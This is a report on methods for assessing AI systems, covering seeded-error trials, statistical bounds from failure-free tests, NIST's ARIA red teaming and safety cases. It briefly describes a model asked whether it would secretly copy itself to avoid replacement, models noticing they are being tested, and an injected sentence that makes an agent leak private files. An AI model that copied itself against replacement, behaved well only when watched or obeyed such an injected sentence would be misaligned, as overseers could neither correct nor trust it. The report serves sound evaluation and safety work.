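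The AI could still make the water safer overall. Suppose that when its advice is right, operators end up with an unsafe dose 1% of the time, compared with 4% in the same situations without AI. If the advice is wrong once in 200 decisions, 10,000 decisions would lead to about 112 unsafe doses with the AI and 403 without. By this count, the AI would do more harm than good only if it were wrong more than about one time in six. But the count treats all unsafe doses as equally harmful. A faulty sensor could make the AI repeat the same large error for hours, which is a good reason to keep the gate. The assessors also can't use the trial to estimate how often the AI is wrong, such as the one in 200 assumed here, because they chose how many errors to insert.

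The seeded errors need to resemble real ones. Anyone would question a dose a hundred times too high, so the assessors should take examples from test logs and past incidents, including errors that look plausible on the screen. They should tell participants beforehand that the AI can be wrong, as proper training would, but not when. Operators may become more watchful after catching one error, so results for the first seeded error are worth reporting separately. Operators will probably catch a smaller share of errors in a real control room, where errors are much rarer, than in the trial.

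The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly this many independent decisions:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 10% of doses are unsafe without AI and 25% are unsafe after wrong advice, this gives 97 decisions. But four decisions by one operator are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the number must be multiplied by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, which gives about 155 decisions, or 39 operators. This estimate is cautious because comparing each operator with themselves removes some of the variation.

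Showing each operator more errors is a poor substitute for recruiting more operators. With 16 unsafe proposals per operator, the trial would still need about 25 operators, and the AI would be wrong 40% of the time, which is clearly unlike a normal shift. A single waterworks may not have 25 operators, so it might have to recruit from other waterworks. A smaller trial can still expose a serious weakness, but it can't establish that errors rarely get through.

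### Are people and AI better together?

The waterworks trial compares operators with and without AI. A stricter comparison adds the AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured all three. It expressed the differences in standard deviations to combine results on different scales.

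On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The first result is relevant if the law or ethics requires a person to decide, and the second if the AI could do the task by itself.

The results depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, combining the two improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks illustrates this.

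| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, human oversight is weakest where people most need the AI's help. This matters more now than in 2023 because AI is better than people at many more tasks. The chatbot trial fits this pattern, since the models did better alone than with their users.

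The human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose between fixed options, but not when they created something, such as a text or an image. Most systems in this report involve choices. Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference on average, so an explanation shouldn't earn credit in a grid just because it appears on the screen.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* later reanalyzed the same studies and gave a more hopeful interpretation. Most of the experiments had never told participants whether their decisions were right, and those that did had somewhat better results. Explanations were associated with a gain over the better of the human or the AI alone when participants also got feedback, and with a loss when they didn't. This makes sense, because people need to know the outcome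 to learn which explanations to trust. But the studies also differed in other ways, so only experiments that vary the feedback can show that it caused the improvement.

Assessors should give participants the same feedback they would get at work. Waterworks operators can see the chlorine level change after each dose, but nurses may never find out whether a patient they sent back to sleep got worse. Correcting nurses after every decision in a trial would exaggerate how well they would learn to use the alert at work.

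### Three levels of testing in one evaluation

NIST has tried to combine different kinds of tests in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that its pilot covered seven applications from five organisations. The three tasks were planning a trip, planning a meal, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot.

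Each task had three levels of testing. In *model testing*, the application received a fixed list of prompts, such as requests for July 4th hamburgers for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for eight people. In *red teaming*, people tried to make it break its rules, for example by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In *field testing*, people used it for a trip, meal or series of their choice. Trained annotators then judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

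NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications, each with a different task. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application doesn't do its job properly.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

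Different levels of testing exposed different problems. The travel planner handled the fixed prompts almost perfectly, but annotators found more broken rules and unnatural dialogue when people used it. The television guide's highest risk score came from field testers, who gave it middling ratings for helpfulness and completeness. The meal planner did badly on basic functions in model testing, though its field testers were fairly satisfied. Each application's overall score is the score from its worst level, so the meal planner gets 6.30, and its field testers' satisfaction doesn't offset its failures in model testing.

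*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible reasons for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the fixed prompts may not resemble real use. The published scores allow a rough check. Annotators rated the field testers' conversations at 3.56, while the testers gave 2.03, which suggests that users missed some problems. But annotators scored model testing much higher, at 6.30, so the difference between fixed prompts and real conversations probably matters more.

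Users may also be unable to recognise a failure. Someone who hasn't seen a series, for example, may not know that they have read its ending. The television guide's field testers typically disagreed strongly that it had revealed spoilers, which gave a risk score of 0, while annotators scored broken rules in the field tests at 3.26. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the annotators' measure also included withholding harmless information.

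The pilot was small, with 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and the high scores for the meal planner came from few conversations. Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the applications because the scores don't yet include a measure of uncertainty. The field testers were also following instructions in a study, so even field testing could not show what happens after months of ordinary use.

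### What appears only in service

Some problems come from the workplace and appear only when people use a system in their daily work. The National Academies describe an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand.

In *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024) studied a system used in UK family doctors' practices. Patients filled in an online form, and the system suggested which team should respond, how (for example by phone) and how urgently. Staff could accept all three suggestions with one click or change any of them.

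To accommodate the AI, the developer had replaced eight urgency labels, such as "24-hour" and "2-week", with three: "urgent", "soon" and "routine". Each old label corresponded to a new one, so the share of patients at each level of urgency should have stayed about the same, but it changed significantly before the AI had any influence. Anyone who simply compared the practices before and after the launch would have attributed this change to the AI.

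The practices also worked in different ways. Those most involved in the early development had teams of doctors who sorted large numbers of requests, and the software suited them. Elsewhere, administrative staff did the sorting, or few patients used the online form. Some practices closed the form once they had received as many requests as they could handle. At some sites, the researchers struggled to find anyone using the new features. The software also changed the work of the staff who booked appointments, but the researchers could not follow the consequences.

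The AI did not always behave as its documentation described. It was supposed to ignore certain forms, such as routine medication reviews, but its search for worrying phrases could still produce suggestions for them. Some forms had also changed before the full launch, and the developer had not yet updated the AI to match.

Wilson and colleagues found possible time savings but no evidence that decisions became more or less accurate. They had no independent record of the right decision for each patient, so accuracy could have changed without their noticing. Measuring accuracy would have required doctors to review a sample of requests without seeing the AI's suggestion or the staff's decision.

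It is better to introduce such a system in two steps. The practice first adopts the new labels and screens without the AI's suggestions, then switches the suggestions on a few weeks later. The assessors can compare the two periods to separate the effect of the AI from that of the new workflow. If some practices switch on the suggestions later than others, the assessors can also allow for seasonal changes, such as a winter rise in infections.

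### Simulation, field trial or staged release

In a field trial, people use the system for real work during a limited study. A staged release puts the system into regular service at a few sites or for a few tasks, then expands its use if the results are good.

| | Realism | Risk to people | Control over conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Limited, because participants know that nobody can get hurt | Almost none | High: assessors can repeat rare events and insert errors |
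| Field trial | High, although people may be more careful while researchers watch | Some, so existing safeguards have to stay in place | Medium: assessors choose the sites and times but not the cases |
| Staged release | Full | Real, but limited at first by the number of people affected | Low: assessors can mainly slow down, stop or go back |

Seeded errors belong in simulation, since putting a wrong dose into a real water supply would be indefensible. Simulation is also the best place to measure how long people take to regain control after the AI fails. The runway assistant's simulator sessions could have included such tests but did not. The National Academies warn that a simulation without real-world uncertainty misses something critical. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* suggests that unrealistic test scenarios explain at least part of the gap between laboratory results and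 performance in use. Assessors can narrow this gap by replaying real shifts, including their interruptions and missing data.

Field trials are better for testing whether a system fits people's work and improves on current practice. Staged release can reveal rare errors and slow changes, such as nurses checking patients less often after the system has gone six months without missing a warning.

A sensible plan for the hospital alert would start with a simulation of the critical scenarios. The system could then run for a month, recording its warnings without showing them to anyone. This adds almost no risk and gives an estimate of how often the AI is wrong on real patients, which the simulation can't provide. Next, the hospital could introduce the alert in one ward during the day, when more doctors are available, before extending it to nights and other wards. It should decide in advance which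 results would stop the expansion. The National Academies also recommend tests with users before software updates, especially those that change what users see or how the system behaves.

### When the AI is an agent

One shortcut for assessing AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and file systems, is to put the questions to the model itself, for instance by describing a situation and asking what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent behaves.

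In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that a new version will replace it tomorrow, and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to notice the same news in an email, among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy. It would then have to work out what the news meant and choose from a huge number of possible actions rather than the questionnaire's two. The model's answer is also a prediction about itself, much like a nurse's "I would notice". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that only experiments can settle how closely answers match actions.

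Watching the agent in a staged scenario is better, but the agent may suspect a test. Some models have written during safety evaluations that they might be in one, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mention this awareness as one reason behaviour in tests may not carry over to real situations. Such remarks don't show that the models behaved differently as a result. But if an agent behaves well when it suspects a test, the assessor can't tell whether it would do the same at work.

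Assessors can largely avoid this problem by seeding errors when they test whether people catch an agent's mistakes, because they then decide what the agent outputs. To learn how the agent itself behaves, they need records of its real work, starting with tasks in which people can check and reverse every action.

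## What a set of cases can prove about safety

One case can show that something is possible. If a manager says that night staff always notice when the hospital alert misses a patient, one such patient whom nobody noticed until morning refutes the claim. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, compares such a case to a black swan, which refutes the claim that all swans are white.

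Several cases can show how a failure arises. If nurses overlooked four correct warnings, all during handover after the outgoing nurse had logged out, the assessors have a likely cause and something to fix. They should also look at handovers in which a nurse did respond, because the outgoing nurse may have logged out early in those cases too.

These cases don't give a failure rate, because the four overlooked warnings could have come from 40 handovers or 40,000. Hospitals also investigate failures far more often than successes.

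### Generalising to a theory or to a population

The social scientist Robert Yin, quoted on the website BetterEvaluation, argues that case studies generalise "to theoretical propositions and not to populations". To generalise this way, researchers first show how their findings bear on a theory, then use the theory to identify other situations where similar events might occur.

One theory could be that the warnings are overlooked when responsibility passes from one person to another and the screen doesn't name the person responsible. If so, warnings should also be overlooked when a patient moves from the recovery room to the ward, but not when the same nurse stays in charge. *Inductive, analogical, and communicative generalization* explains that Yin would have researchers choose some further cases where they expect the same result and some where they expect the opposite. They should also test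 rival explanations. If tiredness is the real cause, nurses should overlook just as many warnings in the hour before handover, when they are nearly as tired but still clearly responsible.

Theories like this support claims such as "naming one responsible nurse will reduce this failure", but not "nurses overlook fewer than 1 in 100 warnings", which describes a population of warnings and so requires a representative sample of them.

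In *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, Bennett (2022) describes how researchers can generalise only to cases that share a defined set of features. The conditions in a safety claim can specify those features. Findings about handovers on a surgical ward may apply to a medical ward with the same screen and staffing, but probably not to intensive care, where each nurse looks after only one or two patients.

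### The argument from the hardest case

A well-chosen case can sometimes support a broad conclusion. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It chose one workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling many. If workers suffered brain damage even there, workers in less careful workplaces probably did too.

The waterworks could use the same reasoning. If experienced operators on a quiet shift miss an obviously unsafe dose, operators on busy shifts will probably miss such doses too. Conversely, if operators notice a subtle error on the busiest shift, they should notice it on easier ones. According to Bennett, passing a hard test or failing an easy one is informative, and the other two outcomes change little. A successful sales demonstration is usually a pass on an easy test, so it adds little evidence of safety.

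For safety claims, failing an easy test is more convincing than passing a hard one. A failure proves that the problem can occur even in good conditions. A success may be luck, since an operator who misses a certain kind of error 30% of the time still has a 70% chance of catching it in any single trial.

It is also difficult to know which case is hardest, because that depends on the risk being tested. A temporary nurse on a busy night is a harder case for understanding the screen than an experienced nurse, but may check every patient because the system is unfamiliar. The experienced nurse is the harder case for over-reliance, since someone who has seen the alert work well for six months may have stopped checking.

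Flyvbjerg made a mistake of this kind when he studied the Danish city of Aalborg. He chose it because rational planning was unusually strong there, so if powerful interests could override planning in Aalborg, they could probably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the study, he realised that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also unusually powerful. He concluded that no universal method can identify such cases with certainty. Assessors should therefore write down beforehand which failure each case tests hardest for, and why, and ask someone who does the job to challenge the reason.

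### What a run without failures proves

In another invented trial, the hospital alert misses a deteriorating patient in 60 simulations, and the nurse notices in time in all 60. To find out what this proves about the failure rate, assume for now that the trials are independent and representative of real shifts. If nurses fail with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The next step is to find the failure rate at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

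(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 60 trials, p is 4.9%. If the true failure rate were higher, 60 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The 4.9% figure is the upper 95% confidence bound, not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be far lower.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
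|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to approve AI systems, applies the exact formula to tests of AI. Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

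The formula also shows that a small simulation can prove little about rates. Eight controllers each tried the runway assistant ISA for one session. If every session had included one wrong sequence and all eight controllers had noticed it, the true rate of missed errors could still have been as high as 31%. The test would still have been worth doing because it could have revealed a serious weakness.

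The calculation still works if a trial fails. One failure in 60 trials raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%. But the assessors have to count that failure and fix the number of trials in advance. If they stop whenever the results look good, the ordinary bound is too low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a bound that stays valid however often someone checks the results, but it requires somewhat more trials. If the designers change the system after a failure, the count of trials for the new version starts from zero.

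A test with no failures is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test in which a model receives 520 harmful requests and never gives a harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, this result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3, because a model with either rate would often get through 520 requests without a harmful answer. Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

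Kaur also finds that, at the higher pair of rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. Both results are reassuring at those rates, because a true rate of 1% would have produced about five harmful answers in 520. The finding therefore doesn't show that a clean result outweighs a warning sign.

### When the trials are not independent

Eight operators who each work through eight scenarios produce 64 trials. If nobody fails, the formula gives a bound of 4.6%. But eight of the successes may come from one careful operator, and a ninth from the same person would add little information about other operators.

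The correction from the seeded-error trial gives a rough idea of the effect. If the correlation between one operator's results is 0.3, the number of effective trials is:

64 / [1 + (8 − 1) × 0.3] = 64 / 3.1 ≈ 21

The bound is then about 14%, three times as high, though this is an approximation. Under a common statistical model in which each operator has their own failure rate, the bound is about 9% for the same correlation. Both are well above 4.6%, and a report that gives only that lowest figure is misleading.

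The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The trial can't be used to estimate it, because all 64 results were the same and so don't show whether failures would cluster in certain operators. The assessors have to take the correlation from earlier trials in which some operators failed, or show the bound for several plausible values. At the extreme, if each operator either always succeeds or always fails, the 64 trials count as only eight and the bound is 31%.

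The scenarios create a second kind of dependence. All eight operators faced the same eight situations, so 64 successes may mean only that these situations were easy. Recruiting more operators wouldn't solve this. A better design would give each of 64 operators one trial in a different, randomly chosen situation. Shared training can also link the results. If an instructor described one of the seeded errors to the whole group the day before, everyone may notice it because of that.

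### Why hand-picked scenarios give no failure rate

The bound applies only to the population from which the trials came. A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calculates how many randomly chosen test cases are needed to estimate the failure rate with confidence, and notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of conditions in real use.

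Assessors choose critical scenarios because they are dangerous, not because they are typical. The 11 scenarios for the hospital alert cover every pair of conditions, but they aren't a random sample of real shifts, so repeating them until there are 300 successes wouldn't show that nurses fail less than 1% of the time on the ward.

Even a small gap in coverage limits what the trials can prove. If the assessors draw 60 trials at random from the situations that make up 95% of shifts, and nobody fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in those situations is 4.9%. But nurses might fail every time in the remaining 5% of shifts, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 9.6%. More trials in the situations already covered could not bring the overall bound below 5%.

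If difficult scenarios really are more likely to produce the failure in question, it is reasonable to treat their results as a cautious estimate, since nurses should do better on ordinary shifts. But the same doubts apply here as in the argument from the hardest case. Nurses may stay alert during a dramatic simulated emergency and be more likely to fail on their tenth quiet night in a row.

Hand-picked scenarios can instead support a *coverage argument*, which is a claim about how thoroughly the assessors searched for hazards. The assessors list the conditions that can vary, show that they have tested all the important combinations, and explain what they did about each failure. Others can challenge the argument by naming a missing condition, such as a power cut that restarts the screen, and the assessors can then add a scenario. Even complete coverage of the list doesn't show how often nurses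 fail.

Some hand-picked scenarios also distinguish a safe design from an unsafe one very well. Suppose 90% of nurses fail a scenario when the screen is badly designed and only 10% fail when it is well designed. A single nurse who succeeds then makes the odds of a good design nine times higher. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts to get as much evidence about a harm that occurs in 0.1% of answers. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and assessors would have to try the scenario with both kinds of screen to find the real figures. If 90% of nurses fail with either screen, the scenario provides no evidence about whether the design is safe.

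### Dividing the claim into parts

Splitting a claim about a rare accident into parts can make it much easier to test. Srivastava calculates the expected harm from a failure by multiplying the probability of the failure, the probability that it causes harm despite the safeguards, and the average severity of that harm. At the waterworks, the first probability is how often the AI proposes an unsafe dose, and the second is how often the operator lets it through.

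Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions lead to an unsafe dose would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. But if the AI makes no errors in 299 representative decisions, the upper bound on its error rate is 1%. If operators then catch all of 299 seeded errors, the upper bound on their failure rate is also 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000 after about 600 trials. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 95%. About 150 trials of each kind would therefore be enough.

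This shortcut works only if the seeded errors are as hard to notice as the AI's real ones. A faulty sensor could mislead both the AI and the operator, so seeded errors that leave the sensor readings correct would overstate how often operators catch the AI's mistakes. The calculation also leaves out harm that doesn't begin with a wrong proposal, such as when an operator replaces a safe dose with an unsafe one. In the waterworks trial described earlier, operators failed to correct a quarter of the unsafe proposals in time, so the plant is far from meeting this standard.

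Engineering can make some trials unnecessary. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses mathematical proof to rule out failures for most of a program's inputs and tests only the rest. Similarly, the waterworks could install a valve that can't release more than a safe amount of chlorine. Engineers could test the valve separately, and the trials with operators could concentrate on doses that are too low.

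### A safety case for the hospital alert

A safety case explains why this evidence, taken together, is good enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four components: the scope in which the case is valid, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The developer usually writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a manager or regulator then decides. The system is presumed unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

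Such cases became common after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question the older approach of following fixed design rules. A system can follow every rule and still be dangerous if nobody foresaw its particular hazards. A completed question grid has the same weakness, because it records answers without explaining why they show that the system is acceptably safe.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* is the facts that support it, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Defeaters* are specific reasons to doubt any of these.

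The top claim for the hospital alert is that version 2.3 is acceptably safe on the adult surgical wards under the conditions stated earlier. The argument is that it holds if the four claims in the table are true. The first is that the system stays within those conditions, the next two are the acceptance criteria, and the last is that staff will notice if things change.

| Claim | Evidence and where it comes from | Possible defeater |
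|---|---|---|
| The wards keep to the limits on training, patient numbers and vital signs | **Grid answers** from managers and nurses, checked against staff rotas and patient records | The rota leaves out temporary nurses who arrive at short notice |
| Doctors reach deteriorating patients at least as soon as today | **Service data** on arrival times before and after a staged release | The hospital hired more doctors in the same month |
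| When the system misses a patient, nurses notice by the next scheduled check in at least nine cases out of ten | **Scenario trials** in a simulator with nurses from these wards | Nurses in the simulator expect something to go wrong |
| The hospital will notice if performance gets worse | **Grid answers** about reporting, and **service data** on what happened after past reports | Nobody has replied to a report for three months |

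The zero-failure bound can be used to test the third claim. If 29 nurses each face one representative missed patient and all notice in time, the bound on failures is 9.8%, just below the permitted 10%. If one nurse fails, the hospital needs 46 trials in total, with no other failures, to meet the same limit. Trials of this size are practical, which is a good reason to set criteria that a trial can test.

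*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as hospital records of nurses overlooking many missed patients. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the incomplete rota. An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the step from evidence to claim. For example, doctors may have arrived sooner after the release, but the extra doctors could explain it.

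People who write safety cases for AI often pay too little attention to the people who use it. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from one research programme on the safety of AI and autonomous systems. Only one, the Welsh ambulance study mentioned earlier, had used a method to understand the wider workplace. Sujan worked on both that study and the review, so an outsider might have judged some of the other projects more generously. Still, a safety case that covers only the algorithm would leave out most of the table above.

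### Do safety cases invite confirmation?

Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades.

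*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter form of safety case, accepts that this bias is a natural concern and notes that outside reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive only occasionally and late. It recommends searching for defeaters throughout the work and recording them, as engineers do in a hazard log. It also suggests writing a *counter-case* arguing that the top claim is false. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, as if the system were on trial.

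According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case doesn't support its top claim until the team has either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. This rule would have helped with ISA, because no one had tested whether controllers notice its errors. In a safety case, that question would have been an open defeater, and someone would have had to order the test or take responsibility for proceeding without it.

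Teams can also misuse defeaters. They can write down ten weak objections, refute them all and appear thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why the team included or dismissed each one, the assumptions behind it, and its possible impact. If the hospital records that it dismissed the worry about temporary nurses because it rarely employs any, a reviewer can see that the reason no longer holds once the hospital starts hiring them every weekend. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) groups defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies, which can help a team find objections it hasn't considered.

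Flyvbjerg defends case studies against a similar charge of bias. He argues that close contact with real events usually forces researchers to give up their preconceptions, and cites several who report that this happened to them. But researchers who never noticed their own bias would not report it. He also describes how Charles Darwin immediately wrote down any fact that contradicted his results, because he found such facts easier to forget than supporting ones. Assessors can do the same during interviews and trials.

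How well these remedies work is unclear. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that little empirical evidence supports this view. Researchers could gather some by planting known flaws in a safety case, giving it to several reviewers, and counting how many flaws they find. Until someone does this, independent review is a sensible precaution, but a favourable review is still an expert opinion.

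### Turning the evidence into a decision

The decision-maker has four main options.

| Decision | When it is appropriate | Example for the hospital alert |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The evidence supports the whole claim and no gate question has failed | Use the system on the wards and shifts that the claim covers |
| Restrict use | The evidence supports a narrower claim | Use it only during the day, because the night trials are unfinished |
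| Redesign | The results are unacceptable and the cause lies in the system or the work around it | Change the warning because nurses confuse patients in neighbouring beds |
| Gather more evidence | The result is uncertain and an affordable test could settle it | Run 20 more trials because one nurse in 29 failed |

Stroeve and colleagues' rules cover three of these but don't list restricting use as a separate outcome, perhaps because they wrote the rules for designs still in development, which aren't yet in use. For a system close to service, restricting use is often the most sensible choice, but the restriction has to work in practice. A memo telling night staff to ignore the alert is weak if the warnings still appear on their screens. Srivastava recommends enforcing an AI system's limits through a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's output. Here, the hospital could switch off the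 display at night.

Gathering more evidence is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. Going from 60 failure-free trials to 120 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 4.9% to 2.5%, which is still far too high if the criterion is 1 failure in 10,000. In that case, the team should divide the claim into parts, add a physical safeguard or choose a different design.

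Srivastava adds that a named person or body should make the decision, for a limited period and with stated conditions. This prevents a trial from becoming permanent just because nobody decided to end it.

### When a verdict lapses

A verdict applies to the system, users and task that the assessors examined. When one of these changes, some of the evidence may still be valid. The table gives examples for the hospital alert.

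| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that may still be valid |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | The model's error rate, and trials with seeded errors based on the old version's mistakes | Staff rotas, and results on how nurses handle other alarms |
| New users, such as temporary nurses | Trials of what people notice and understand | The model's error rate on the same kinds of patients |
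| A new task, such as deciding who can go home | Nearly everything, starting with the use case and critical scenarios | Some technical tests, such as whether vital signs arrive on time |

Srivastava proposes labelling every piece of evidence with the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date, and the components it depends on. After a change, assessors repeat only the tests that depend on the changed part. This saves work, but it relies on the listed dependencies being right. For example, a more accurate model may seem to affect only the technical tests, but nurses may check patients less carefully because the model is so often right. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

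Expiry dates are useful even if nobody changes the software, because staffing, patients and people's habits change gradually. Clymer and colleagues recommend approving a system for a fixed period, reassessing it before any extension, and withdrawing approval if new evidence invalidates the safety case. A sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues also sets capability limits. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training of the model. The developer has to write a new case for anything beyond these limits.

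Defeaters can also appear after approval, for example when an incident at another hospital reveals a fault that nobody had considered. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore recommends having a way to investigate new defeaters quickly, starting with the most significant.

### Why general-purpose agents are harder

Stroeve and colleagues exclude systems that keep learning in use because these have no stable configuration to assess during design. They also leave out generative AI, which is likely to need additional methods that they haven't studied. Similarly, the guidance on banks' models that US regulators issued in April 2026 leaves out generative and agentic AI, according to Srivastava.

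Almost every step in this section is harder for a general-purpose agent, which takes on many kinds of tasks. The zero-failure bound requires a representative sample of tasks, but nobody can list in advance what millions of users will ask for. A company can sample last month's requests, but people may use the agent differently once they learn what it can do. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so even the list of hazards may be out of date.

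The trials are also less independent than they appear, because copies of an agent share the same model, and a weakness in one is probably a weakness in all. If an attacker finds a sentence that makes the agent send out private files, that sentence may work on every copy. A thousand successful runs on similar tasks can therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand on tasks that differ in important ways. The agent may also recognise that some of the trials are tests.

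A verdict on an agent can quickly become outdated, because changing its instructions, giving it a new tool or connecting it to another database creates a new configuration. Lee and colleagues add that many organisations use models owned by other companies, which may update them without notice. A hospital using such a model may not know that its evidence is out of date. Its contract should require either notice of updates or a fixed version, and the hospital should regularly rerun a small set of critical scenarios to detect changes.

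Trials alone are not a practical way to show that the worst outcomes are unlikely enough. In their sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. Showing by observation alone that the risk is lower would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Buhl and colleagues instead argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause one. This argument gets harder to make as models improve, so developers of more capable systems have to rely on safeguards or on evidence about how the model behaves.

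Assessors can show much more about an agent that has a specific job and firm limits. Srivastava gives the invented example of an agent that handles refunds. One claim is that a check on the company's server rejects refunds above a set limit, whatever the model writes. Engineers can inspect that check and try to get around it without predicting every conversation. The result still doesn't show that the agent makes good decisions about smaller refunds, and a thousand small mistakes could cost more than one large one. The company therefore also needs a limit on the daily total and a person who reviews a random sample of refunds.
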